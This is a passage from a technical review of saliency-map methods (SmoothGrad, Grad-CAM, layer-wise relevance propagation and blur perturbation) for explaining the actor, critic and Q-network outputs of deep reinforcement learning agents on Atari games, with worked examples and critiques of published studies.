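S(s) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(s + εₙ).

Each εₙ is a noise image, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of f, so a single ReLU unit switching on or off affects it less. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used N = 20 and σ = 0.1, so each map took 20 backward passes instead of one.

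Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the screen keeps the outputs separate. A shift common to all actions still cancels in the centred advantage, provided that a* remains the action chosen on the unaltered screen. Otherwise, some noisy copies may contribute the gradient of a different action. *Attention Trajectories* computes its SmoothGrad maps from the last hidden layer, which the actor and critic heads share, so the maps do not separate the two.

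SmoothGrad's averaging did not reliably make the maps sharper. In custom versions of Pong, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both put more than 60% of their total saliency on the background. In Breakout, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did for two kinds of actor-critic agent. The paper suggests that saliency belonging to the ball or the score display spread into the bricks and that averaging amplified it. The paper also sums absolute saliency values over each object's pixels, which may contribute because a large object like the wall of bricks collects more noise than the ball.

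### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid pixel-level noise by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of feature maps Lₖ, coarse grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs. For an action's logit z(a), the method computes

αₖ = the average of ∂z(a)/∂Lₖ(i,j) over all grid positions,

map(i,j) = ReLU(Σ αₖ Lₖ(i,j)), summed over k,

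and enlarges the result to the size of the screen.

The map is smooth because it contains few values. In the common three-layer network, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells, and enlarging it to 84 × 84 pixels turns each cell into a block 12 pixels wide. Neighbouring cells respond to patches of screen centred only 8 pixels apart, so enlarging the grid this way shifts highlights towards the edges of the screen. For example, the corner cell's block is centred about 6 pixels from each edge, although the patch it responds to is centred about 18 pixels in. Rosynski and colleagues found that maps from the later layers placed objects less precisely, and they got their best results from the first layer.

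In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) applied Grad-CAM to the actor of an A3C agent. They replaced the final ReLU with ELU, a similar function that allows negative outputs, but none below −1. In Pong, they compared an agent trained on 500,000 frames with one trained on at least 40 million. The map for the less trained agent followed the ball as the paddle moved to meet it. The fully trained agent had found a shot that won every rally, and it retreated to a corner after playing it.

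Other maps were harder to read. Some in Pong covered everything except the ball, and some in Seaquest looked random. ELU may partly explain this. Weitkamp and colleagues' maps range from 0 to 1, so any negative results must be rescaled. If the rescaling sets the lowest value to 0, cells with no effect on the action show up on the map whenever another cell counts against that action.

Grad-CAM maps are also less specific to an action than the formula suggests. In the shooting game BeamRider, the map highlighted the icons of the three remaining torpedoes even when the agent chose a move that didn't fire one. Weitkamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had not learned to use torpedoes properly. But they mapped a raw logit, and the icons could have raised the logits of all actions equally, which would not affect the choice of move. Centring the logits before computing the map would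 distinguish these explanations.

Rosynski and colleagues found no link between Grad-CAM maps and actions in Seaquest, such as a highlight on the fish that the submarine was chasing or avoiding. This could be because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the grid. Suppose that one feature map detects enemies, and that an enemy on the left raises the logit for "left" while an enemy on the right lowers it by the same amount. The average is zero, so neither enemy appears. This matters less for an image classifier, because a dog is evidence for "dog" anywhere in the picture. Similarly, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) note in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* that a game-playing agent's convolutional layers, unlike a classifier's, are not trained to distinguish classes.

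*Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM* (Joo and Kim, 2019) also mapped A3C agents. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) reports that these maps generally highlighted the more crucial parts of the screen. A follow-up, *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM* (Joo and Kim, 2020), suggests that this partly reflects general object detection. Joo and Kim took an agent trained only on the shooting game Demon Attack and gave it 1,000 images from each of four other games. They measured how closely its maps matched the objects on screen, using an image-similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.62 for Phoenix and 0.46 for Pong, but only 0.17 for Seaquest. An agent that has never played Pong has no good reason for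 its moves there, so a map that outlines Pong's objects is weak evidence about why an agent acts.

Averaging the gradients over positions should do less harm to a Grad-CAM map of the critic, because an enemy usually lowers the state value wherever it is. However, the enemy's features then get a negative weight, and the final ReLU removes them. A Grad-CAM map of V(s) therefore shows only what raises the estimate, and dangers appear only in a map of −V(s).

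Weitkamp and colleagues left the critic out of their saliency maps, which weakens one of their conclusions. Their Seaquest agent never learned to surface and died when its oxygen ran out. The oxygen bar stayed dark in the actor's map, and they suggest that the agent may never have connected the bar with the end of the game. The dueling agent that Rosynski and colleagues trained on Seaquest never learned to surface either, but the bar showed up in the map of its value stream. An agent's value estimate can depend on the oxygen level even if the agent hasn't learned what to do about it, and a map of the actor alone would miss this.

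## Layer-wise relevance propagation on deep Q-networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the input pixels instead of measuring how sensitive the output is to each one. If a DQN gives "left" an action value of 3.0, LRP distributes 3.0 units of "relevance" over the screen, and each pixel's score is the amount it receives. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Like a gradient map, an LRP map takes one forward and one backward pass.

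### The conservation rule

In LRP, the relevances of all input pixels have to add up to the explained output:

Σ Rₚ = f(s), summed over all pixels p.

Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns the output unit a relevance of f(s), its value for state s. It then redistributes this relevance backward through the network to the input pixels, and the total must stay the same at every layer.

Conservation alone hardly restricts the map. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that giving every pixel an equal share satisfies it, as does giving the whole output to the first pixel. The map depends on the rule for splitting one unit's relevance among its inputs.

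Suppose that unit j has the activity aⱼ = ReLU(Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), where aᵢ is the activity of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and bⱼ is a bias. The product zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues splits relevance in proportion to these contributions:

relevance passed from j to i = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / Σ zₕⱼ, where the sum runs over all inputs h of unit j.

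The relevance Rᵢ of unit i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives exactly gradient times input. Dividing Rᵢ by aᵢ leaves Σ wᵢⱼ · (Rⱼ/aⱼ), summed over the active units j, which is the chain rule for derivatives. LRP maps look different from gradient-times-input maps because researchers use other splitting rules.

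### One layer by hand

In a simple example, a unit has two inputs and no bias. The first input has activity 1 and weight 3, so it contributes 3. The second has activity 0.5 and weight −2, so it contributes −1. The unit's output is 2, and it has a relevance of 2 to pass down.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, list four alternatives to the basic rule. Each replaces the fraction zᵢⱼ / Σ zₕⱼ with another:

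- epsilon rule: zᵢⱼ / (Σ zₕⱼ ± ε), where ε is a small positive number that takes the sign of the sum;
- alpha-beta rule: α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σ zₕⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σ zₕⱼ⁻, where ⁺ keeps only positive contributions, ⁻ keeps only negative ones, and α + β = 1;
- w-squared rule: wᵢⱼ² / Σ wₕⱼ²;
- flat rule: 1 divided by the number of inputs.

For the example unit, they give these results:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
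|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| W-squared | 1.38 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The basic rule keeps the sign of each contribution but becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 1 from the layer above would become 30 for one input and −29 for the other. With ε = 0.5, the epsilon rule reduces these to 5 and about −4.8. The rule reduces the relevance passed through such units far more than through the one in the table, which loses only a fifth. The map becomes less noisy and keeps its signs, but its total falls short of the output.

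With α = 1 and β = 0, the alpha-beta rule ignores negative contributions and gives all of a unit's relevance to the inputs that raise its output. Many papers call this the z⁺ rule. If the explained output is positive, no pixel can get a negative score, and large positive and negative scores no longer appear side by side. However, Montavon and colleagues point out that a map without negative values relies on the assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 keeps the negative evidence and scales up the positive evidence to compensate.

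The w-squared rule is used for the first layer, where an input of zero means a black pixel. Under the other contribution-based rules, a black pixel gets no relevance, however much the network depends on it being black. The w-squared rule is based on the smallest change to the inputs that would bring the unit's output to zero. Each input changes in proportion to its weight, so the part of the output lost through input i is proportional to wᵢⱼ · wᵢⱼ. In the example, the first input would fall from 1 to about 0.54 and the second would rise from 0.5 to about 0.81. The second input gets positive relevance because the output would be lower if that input were brighter.

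This makes the map less sharp. The fractions depend only on the weights, so a first-layer filter spreads its relevance over its 8 × 8 patch in the same pattern whatever is on the screen. A bright area around the ball may partly reflect the size of the filter.

### Relevance in Breakout and Pinball

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to DQNs with the standard three convolutional and two fully connected layers. They propagated relevance back from the largest action value, using the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the upper layers. At the input, they switched to the w-squared rule so that the black background could receive relevance. This produced a 4 × 84 × 84 block of scores, one for each pixel of each frame in the stack. They summed the scores across the four frames, divided by the largest absolute score, and enlarged the map to the original screen size.

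Dividing each map's relevance scores by the largest score removes their link to the size of the output, so equally bright patches in two maps may represent different amounts of action value.

Early in a game of Breakout, almost all the relevance was on the ball. The paddle received relevance only briefly, when the ball was falling and close to it. Later, the agent aimed at the leftmost column of bricks to dig a tunnel, and relevance gathered there as well as on the ball. Once the ball had broken through, the area above the wall stayed relevant even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as a clear sign of the agent's strategy of keeping the ball above the wall.

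They also measured how relevance changed during training. They trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved every network after every epoch. A fully trained network then played 2,000 frames, and they took 500 from the early part of the game and 500 from the late part as inputs for all the saved networks. Because every network received the same frames, differences between their maps had to come from the networks. For each object, they computed

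r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the frame) · (area of the frame / area of the object).

A value of 1 means that the object's pixels are no more relevant than the average pixel. Better-trained networks predict higher action values and so have more relevance to distribute, and the measure also corrects for this. The "tunnel" was the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall.

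Relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after about 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off at around epoch 80. The networks gave the ball high relevance before they could play even moderately well.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a shift in strategy, and a comparison of network designs somewhat supports this interpretation. In a network with only one fully connected layer, the ball and paddle quickly became relevant, but the tunnel never did. This network played below human level and returned the ball only about three times out of four. In a network with two convolutional layers instead of three, the ball and paddle became relevant about five epochs later than in the standard network, but the tunnel eventually became more relevant.

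The size of the agent's replay memory, the store of past moments of play it learns from, also affected how relevance shifted to the tunnel. With 50,000 moments, the shift came earlier but more gradually, and less relevance ended up on the tunnel. With 5 million, it came later and more abruptly. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the larger memory retained unskilled early games for longer, while the smaller one held too few examples of skilled play.

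A growing share of relevance on the tunnel could also mean the networks have learned that a tunnel predicts reward, before or without learning to aim for one. Either kind of learning would raise the tunnel's relevance in a map of an action value, because the action value includes the value of the state.

The Pinball agent shows more clearly what a map can add to watching the game. The agent never used the flippers, and they received no relevance at any point. Instead, it steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty. At first, relevance was concentrated on the ball and on a pipe at the top right, which the agent sent the ball through four times to earn an extra ball. The icons at the bottom of the screen that count these passes were also relevant. After the fourth pass, relevance shifted from the icons to a pipe at the top left, where the agent could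 keep scoring indefinitely.

With a positive-only rule, a dark object could still lower the action value. The agent's behaviour makes this unlikely for the flippers, because they look the same in every frame as long as the agent doesn't use them, so they can't help the network predict reward. Erasing them from the screen and checking whether the action values change would settle the question.

### Relevance maps and gradient maps of the same networks

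In an appendix, Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the Breakout measurements with gradient maps of the same six networks on 500 frames. For each pixel, they took the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives for the four frames. They call this method sensitivity analysis.

The gradient maps were more spread out than the LRP maps, and brighter around the ball than on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the bright places are where the ball would have to be to change the action value most. None of the networks' gradient maps highlighted the tunnel at any stage of training, so they did not show the change that appeared in the LRP maps.

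They conclude that LRP gives clearer results. Its pictures are clearer, but this does not establish that LRP is more accurate, because they did not alter the highlighted pixels to test which map better predicted the effect on the agent's output. The measure r also favours maps with a dark background, because scattered noise raises the frame's average and so lowers every object's score.

The two methods can also disagree about the tunnel without either being wrong. Making the tunnel's black pixels slightly brighter may hardly affect the action value, even if filling the tunnel with bricks would. The w-squared rule gives those pixels relevance whenever they lie in the input patch of an active first-layer unit that has received relevance. For example, a unit that responds to the edge of the remaining bricks would put some relevance on the gap beside them.

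### Passing relevance only to the strongest contributor

The z⁺ rule produces no negative scores, but it can still spread relevance over much of the screen. Huber, Schiller and André (2019) wanted maps that people without training in machine learning could read. Their paper, *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, draws on social science research that found people prefer explanations that pick out a few causes to ones that list them all.

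The argmax rule passes all of a unit's relevance to the input with the largest contribution. If three inputs contribute 3, 2.9 and 1, the z⁺ rule gives them 43%, 42% and 14% of the relevance, whereas the argmax rule gives the first input 100%. The total relevance stays the same, so the rule satisfies conservation. But a tiny change in the frame that raised the second contribution above the first would move all the relevance to the second input.

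Huber, Schiller and André use the argmax rule only between convolutional layers. They keep the z⁺ rule in the fully connected layers. They also use it from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, because the argmax rule would leave only a few isolated dots there. As a result, their maps cannot highlight black pixels, such as those in the Breakout tunnel.

They compared the two rules on one frame from each of three games:

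| Game | Highlighted by the z⁺ rule | Left by the argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | Cars and the edges of the road | The cars just ahead |
| Space Invaders | Most of the aliens and all the obstacles | Aliens on the outside of the formation, which the agent can hit |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Nearly all the objects in the maze | The area around the player |

Showing only the highest scores from the z⁺ rule alone can produce a similar effect. Huber, Schiller and André tried this with the top 42 values. In Space Invaders the result resembled their own map, but in Ms. Pac-Man the same cut-off removed the player's position.

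The argmax maps are easier to read, but they don't show that the agent ignores everything they leave out. In Space Invaders, Huber, Schiller and André infer from them that the agent pays no attention to the obstacles, which shield the player from enemy fire, and that an optimal strategy may not need the obstacles. Yet the z⁺ map of the same network in the same frame gives relevance to all the obstacles. The argmax rule removes them because other inputs contribute more. If the obstacles were the second-largest contributor to every unit, they would be invisible in the argmax map but could still decide the agent's move.

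### Where the propagation starts

A map explains whichever output value the propagation starts from, while the rule for splitting relevance affects how clean the map looks. Lapuschkin and colleagues started from the chosen action's value, which combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, so their maps distribute both together.

Suppose that the last hidden layer of the Breakout agent has two units, both with activity 1, one responding to the score and one to the ball. For "left" their weights are 2.45 and 0.55. For the other three actions the score unit again has a weight of 2.45, while the ball unit has weights of −0.05, −0.05 and −0.45. This gives the familiar action values of 3.0, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.0. The first step of LRP then depends on the start as follows:

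| Start | Score unit | Ball unit |
|---|---|---|
| Action value of "left" | 2.45 | 0.55 |
| Mean action value | 2.45 | 0 |
| Centred advantage of "left" | 0 | 0.55 |

To start from the centred advantage, a researcher adds an output unit whose weights are the chosen action's weights minus the average weights of all the actions. Contributions shared by all the actions then cancel before relevance is propagated. Subtracting one finished map from another doesn't reliably cancel them, because the z⁺ rule rescales the positive contributions separately for each output. A feature that adds the same amount to all the action values can therefore get different scores in different maps.

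Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the gap between the largest and smallest action values in Breakout, divided by the largest. For a fully trained network, this ratio was close to zero on most frames and rose sharply only when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to respond. So on most frames, a map of the largest action value shows almost entirely what the four action values have in common.

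The cloud above the bricks probably belongs to that common part, since it persisted when the ball was below the wall. If so, it is evidence that the network predicts reward from that area, but not that the area affects the paddle's next move. A map that starts from the centred advantage should lose most of the cloud and keep the ball and paddle. It should also be nearly blank on most frames, but dividing each map by its own maximum would hide this. Using one brightness scale for the whole game would show when the choice of action matters.

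A dueling network already separates the two parts, and Huber, Schiller and André worked out how to pass relevance through the step that combines them. They divide the relevance of Q(s,a) in proportion to the positive parts of the value stream's output B(s) and the centred advantage, written C(s,a) here:

- value stream: Q(s,a) · B⁺ / (B⁺ + C⁺);
- advantage stream: Q(s,a) · C⁺ / (B⁺ + C⁺).

For the action "left" in Breakout, with B = 2.45 and C = 0.55, the streams receive relevance of exactly 2.45 and 0.55. Huber, Schiller and André drew the value stream's relevance in red and the advantage stream's in green.

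The formulas give odd results when the state value is negative, as it can be in Pong, where the agent loses a point whenever it misses the ball. If the state value B is −1 and the advantage C is 0.3, the action value is −0.7. The formulas then assign all of this −0.7 to the advantage stream, so pixels that support the action get negative scores.

A less visible problem is that the advantage stream gets the right amount of relevance but passes it down from the raw output X(s,a) instead of the centred advantage. The raw output can include an offset that all the actions share. Suppose a unit responding to the score adds 10 to every raw advantage, and the ball adds 0.55 to that of "left". If the ball's effects on the four actions average to zero, the centred advantage of "left" is 0.55, and the stream receives 0.55. The next step splits this in the ratio of 10 to 0.55, so the score gets about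 0.52 and the ball about 0.03. The green map would then show the score, which has no effect on the choice.

Starting from a unit with centred weights also avoids this. Huber, Schiller and André decided against separate maps of the two streams because B(s) and the raw advantage X(s,a) don't add up to the action value. Two maps that start from B(s) and the centred advantage together conserve the action value, because those quantities do add up to it.

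### Whether positive-only rules can tell two outputs apart

The choice of starting point matters only if the backward pass preserves its effect on the map. In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues argued that many methods that modify the backward pass fail to do this. They tested eight, including LRP and guided backpropagation, and found that the maps from all but one were independent of the weights in the network's later layers.

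Positive-only rules can make the result depend very little on where the relevance starts, because they average it again at each layer. Suppose unit A passes 70% of its relevance to unit P in the layer below and 30% to unit Q, while unit B passes 40% to P and 60% to Q. P then gets 70% of the relevance if it all starts in A and 40% if it all starts in B. After a second layer with the same percentages, the figures are 61% and 52%, and after a third they are about 58% and 56%. Rules with negative shares can keep the two results distinct, since relevance from one path can cancel relevance from another.

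For Atari agents, this would make maps of the value and the action look alike, even though the network computes the two outputs differently. The convolutional layers cannot cause all of this loss. Each unit in the last convolutional layer passes relevance only to the 36 × 36 patch it depends on, so these layers can't merge a map centred on the paddle with one centred on the top of the wall. In a fully connected layer, however, every unit can send relevance to any position on the screen. The z⁺ rule blends the patterns of up to 512 such units, and the result may mostly reflect which convolutional units are active.

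Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, checked the argmax rule on agents trained to play Pac-Man. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and adding one layer at a time, and compared each new map with the original. A map that does not depend on what the network has learned should stay the same. They averaged each of three similarity measures over 1,000 game states.

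Randomising the weights changed the maps, so the maps depend on the learned weights. But randomising the fully connected layers changed them so little that Huber, Weitz and colleagues conclude the maps do not discriminate between outputs. One of the three similarity measures stayed high partly because the maps share large areas of zeros, but the other two followed the pattern that Sixt and colleagues found.

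This answers only part of the objection and leaves open the part that matters most for separating value from policy. The two streams of a dueling network differ only in their fully connected layers, and the action values of a plain DQN differ only in the weights of the last layer. An argmax map may therefore show fairly well which objects the network responds to without showing which of them affect the choice of action. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly proposes that the maps from this whole group of methods represent the input information used in a decision and do not score the inputs.

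Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), a group that includes most of LRP's inventors, defend LRP by criticising the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the map from before the weights changed. They also show that strongly active units are likely to keep contributing strongly after the layers above them are randomised, so an accurate map should change only to a limited extent. In their experiments on three image classifiers, several versions of LRP were better than plain gradients at finding regions that lowered the classifier's score when blurred. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the weights, not to rank methods.

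That is a good reason not to discard LRP over its randomisation scores. But it does not show that LRP can distinguish between two outputs of one network, because the blurring test measured one output at a time. If the ball matters to both the value and the action, a map that highlights the ball will pass the test for either.

Binder and colleagues made some of their maps with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Doing the same in a DQN might improve its maps, because it would preserve negative evidence in the layers where the value and the choice of action diverge. A researcher could then make one map from the mean action value and another from the centred advantage, and compare them over many frames. If the two remained nearly identical even when the ball was about to reach the paddle, the maps could not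 be used to separate value from policy.

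## Blurring one region at a time: perturbation maps for actor and critic

Gradient and relevance maps both depend on a backward pass through the network, and some versions of that pass make the maps for different outputs hard to tell apart. The blur saliency method of Greydanus and colleagues needs no backward pass. It blurs a small region of the screen, runs the agent again, and directly measures how much the policy and the value estimate change. These measurements give separate maps for the actor and the critic.

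### The procedure

The agent receives one 80 × 80 greyscale frame I, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a memory vector left over from earlier frames. To map that frame, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the agent on I and record the logits z(a) and the state value V.
2. Make a blurred copy A of the whole frame with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. Each pixel of A is a weighted average of the pixels around it.
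3. Pick a location and build a mask M, a Gaussian bump centred there with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). The mask is 1 at its centre and fades towards 0.
4. Mix the two images pixel by pixel: I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A.
5. Run the agent on I′ with the same memory as in step 1, and record z′(a) and V′.
6. Score the location: ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))² for the actor, summed over all actions, and ½ (V − V′)² for the critic.
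7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at every fifth pixel in both directions. Enlarge the two grids of scores to the size of the screen, and add the actor's to the blue channel and the critic's to the red.

Sampling every fifth pixel gives 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames per map instead of 6,400. The same runs can produce both the actor and critic maps, because each run returns both the logits and the value. A video of 2,000 frames still takes more than half a million runs, whereas a gradient map takes one backward pass per frame and output.

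The gaps in the grid do little harm. Away from the frame's edges, every pixel is within 2 pixels of a sampled location horizontally and vertically, so the mask still reaches at least 0.85 of full strength. But the score squares the change in output, so if an output responds in proportion to how much of the ball the blur removes, the ball's peak score drops by up to about 27% when it sits between sampled locations. A moving ball can therefore flicker slightly in a saliency video even though the network's dependence on it is constant.

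The mask also sets the size of the highlights. Under the same assumption, the score falls to half its peak about 4 pixels from the ball, so a ball one or two pixels wide produces a bright spot about 8 pixels across. When the ball is that close to the paddle, their spots merge.

### Why blur, why logits, and why only the newest frame

Blur adds less new edge and colour information than a grey square does, because it fills each region with a local average and leaves a plain background unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues describe it as adding uncertainty about position, so smearing the ball in Pong makes the policy less certain where the ball is. However, the smear stays centred on the ball's true position, so the network mainly loses contrast.

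Blur can still add information. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents mistook the blurred spot for their target.

Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits than from probabilities, which barely change when the agent is confident. In an invented Breakout example, the logit of "left" is 6, the other three are 0, and blurring the ball lowers the 6 to 4. The probability of "left" only falls from 0.99 to 0.95. If the logit had instead dropped from 1 to −1, the probability would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.11. The logit score is 2 in both cases, but the same formula applied to the probabilities gives a score more than 60 times smaller in the first case than in the second.

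Greydanus and colleagues blur only the newest frame and leave the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. If that memory is enough to predict where the ball will be, the map can show low saliency at the ball even though the policy depends on its position.

They separately tried to measure the memory by shrinking the memory vector by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout the effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle, but in Space Invaders there was no clear pattern. They call these results preliminary because the policy might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at such a moment, rather than especially dependent on its memory. Comparing the effect with that of an equally small random change to the memory would help tell these two explanations apart.

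### The score as a squared directional derivative

Greydanus and colleagues explain the advantage of their maps over Jacobian saliency by relating the blur score to a derivative. Let f be a logit or the state value, let d = I′ − I be the change that the blur makes, and let v be the direction of d. The directional derivative ∇ᵥf is the rate at which f changes as the frame moves in that direction. For a small change,

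f(I′) − f(I) ≈ ‖d‖ · ∇ᵥf(I), and so the score is about ½ ‖d‖² · (∇ᵥf(I))².

An ordinary gradient allows for every possible change to the pixels, including specks that never occur in the game. Blurring restricts the change to one local, visually meaningful direction per location. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that this restriction is why people find their maps easier to interpret, but they did not test it.

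The factor ‖d‖² in the formula is large where the screen has fine, high-contrast detail and zero where the screen is flat. A blur map therefore combines the network's sensitivity with the amount of detail the blur can remove.

The change can also be large. In the earlier example of a saturated output, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2b), the derivative at full ball brightness is zero in every direction. Blur reduces the brightness b of a ball two pixels in size from 1 to about 0.03, which lowers f from 1 to 0.07 and gives a score of 0.43. The method succeeds here because of the size of the change, not its direction.

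The claim that blur is "meaningful" also has limits, because no real frame of Breakout contains a blurred ball. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* classifies blurring as a distortion, a change to the pixels that doesn't match any change in the game's state, and warns that the network's behaviour on such images may not be well defined.

Greydanus and colleagues' published code draws a gradient map and a blur map for the same frame of Breakout. This visual comparison also favours blur because the gradient map has a separate value for each pixel, while the blur map interpolates between 256 samples that each cover a wide patch. The blur map would look smoother even if both methods had found the same dependence. Smoothing the gradients with the same mask first would make the comparison fairer. As with the gradient maps, the code scales the actor and critic differently for display, multiplying the actor's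 blur scores by 200 and the critic's by 100, so the brightness of the two colours is not comparable.

### Actor and critic maps in three games

Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout for 40 million frames each, and all three played well above human level. They then made saliency videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and looked for patterns. Their accounts of the agents' strategies are interpretations of these videos.

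The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, and after the shot they highlighted only the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent behave deterministically, and that it had therefore overfitted to this opponent.

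They did not test this by, for example, changing how the opponent moves. The ball could be dark for at least two other reasons. The memory may already hold the ball's course, or the network may not need to see the ball because the opponent's paddle follows it, so the screen shows the ball's height twice. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of over 99% between the two heights. If a network can read the height from either object, blurring only one changes little, and both may stay dark. Blurring both at once would reveal this.

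Other Pong agents do rely on the opponent's paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, agents trained with DQN or PPO, another common training algorithm, dropped to the level of random play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shortcut. These results show that a Pong agent can overfit to its opponent without memorising a series of moves, but they don't show how the agent that Greydanus and colleagues mapped plays, because it is a different agent.

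After the kill shot, it makes sense that the ball is bright in the critic's saliency map, because a point is about to be scored. No move can affect the rally any more, so if the ball is also bright in the actor's map, blurring it changes the logits even though no choice depends on it.

In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that the agent picked out individual aliens rather than spraying shots at dense groups. First the actor's map highlighted one alien, while the critic's map was still bright around an alien that the agent had just destroyed. Then, as the agent fired at the new target, the critic's map highlighted it too. Greydanus and colleagues interpret this as the agent aiming and then anticipating the reward. Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the ship, and the researchers suggest that this area may help the agent judge whether it has cover or a clear shot.

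One would expect this order if the actor's map shows what matters for the next move and the critic's map shows where reward will come from. But the evidence consists of selected moments. Counting how often the agent next hit the marked alien, compared with its neighbours, would test this interpretation without changing the game.

Policy and value separate most clearly in Breakout. The trained agent's actor map highlighted the ball and the paddle, while its critic map highlighted the far left of the wall, where the agent was digging a tunnel. The relevance maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues also marked the tunnel, but could not separate its effect on the move from its effect on the expected reward. The perturbation maps showed the tunnel mainly affecting the value estimate, at least in this agent.

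The agent seemed to enter and leave a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. This surprised Greydanus and colleagues, who had expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and stay salient. In their example, the critic's map was fairly dark, but 20 frames later it was bright at the left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames.

A re-run of the same trained agent supports part of this. xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for a library of saliency tools, re-implements the method and applies it to about 600 frames of a new game. Holes in the wall strongly affected the value estimate, and the areas above the paddle and around the ball affected both outputs. The result therefore does not depend on the original code, but another agent might behave differently.

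The perturbation measurements show that the value estimate depends on the region of the tunnel in these frames. The claim that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels is an inference from them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* later studied a different Breakout agent and found that the highlights did not follow the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways.

### Maps during training and maps of weak agents

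Greydanus and colleagues also saved each agent every ten million frames of training and computed saliency maps for each version on the same frames. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the untrained agents' maps were diffuse. The Breakout actor's map then narrowed to the ball and the paddle, and the critic's map later brightened at the upper left of the wall. The maps of half-trained Space Invaders agents highlighted the area around the shield in front of the ship, which fits a strategy of staying alive and firing without aim. The maps of fully trained agents highlighted individual aliens, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, the maps changed only slightly. Greydanus (2017) says in a blog post about the work that the Pong maps at first covered both paddles and the ball evenly, and that later in training the opponent faded from them during the kill shot.

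These observations again come from only a few frames, but the general trend has some quantitative support. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 analysis in which the perturbation maps of Atari agents came to resemble records of human gaze during training, and the resemblance was closer in agents that played better.

Three further agents never reached human level, and Greydanus and colleagues used the actor's maps to look for reasons:

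| Game | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Corridors that the player had cleared of dots | The ghosts and the player |
| Frostbite | The goal at the top of the screen | The platform to jump to next |
| Enduro | Distant mountains | The car ahead |

After seeing the Ms. Pac-Man map, the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from. They would need to retrain the agent with a penalty to prove that its absence caused the poor play, but the example shows that a map can suggest useful hypotheses. The other two diagnoses remain guesses. In Enduro, for instance, they presume that the agent steered by the mountains.

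### The hint pixels

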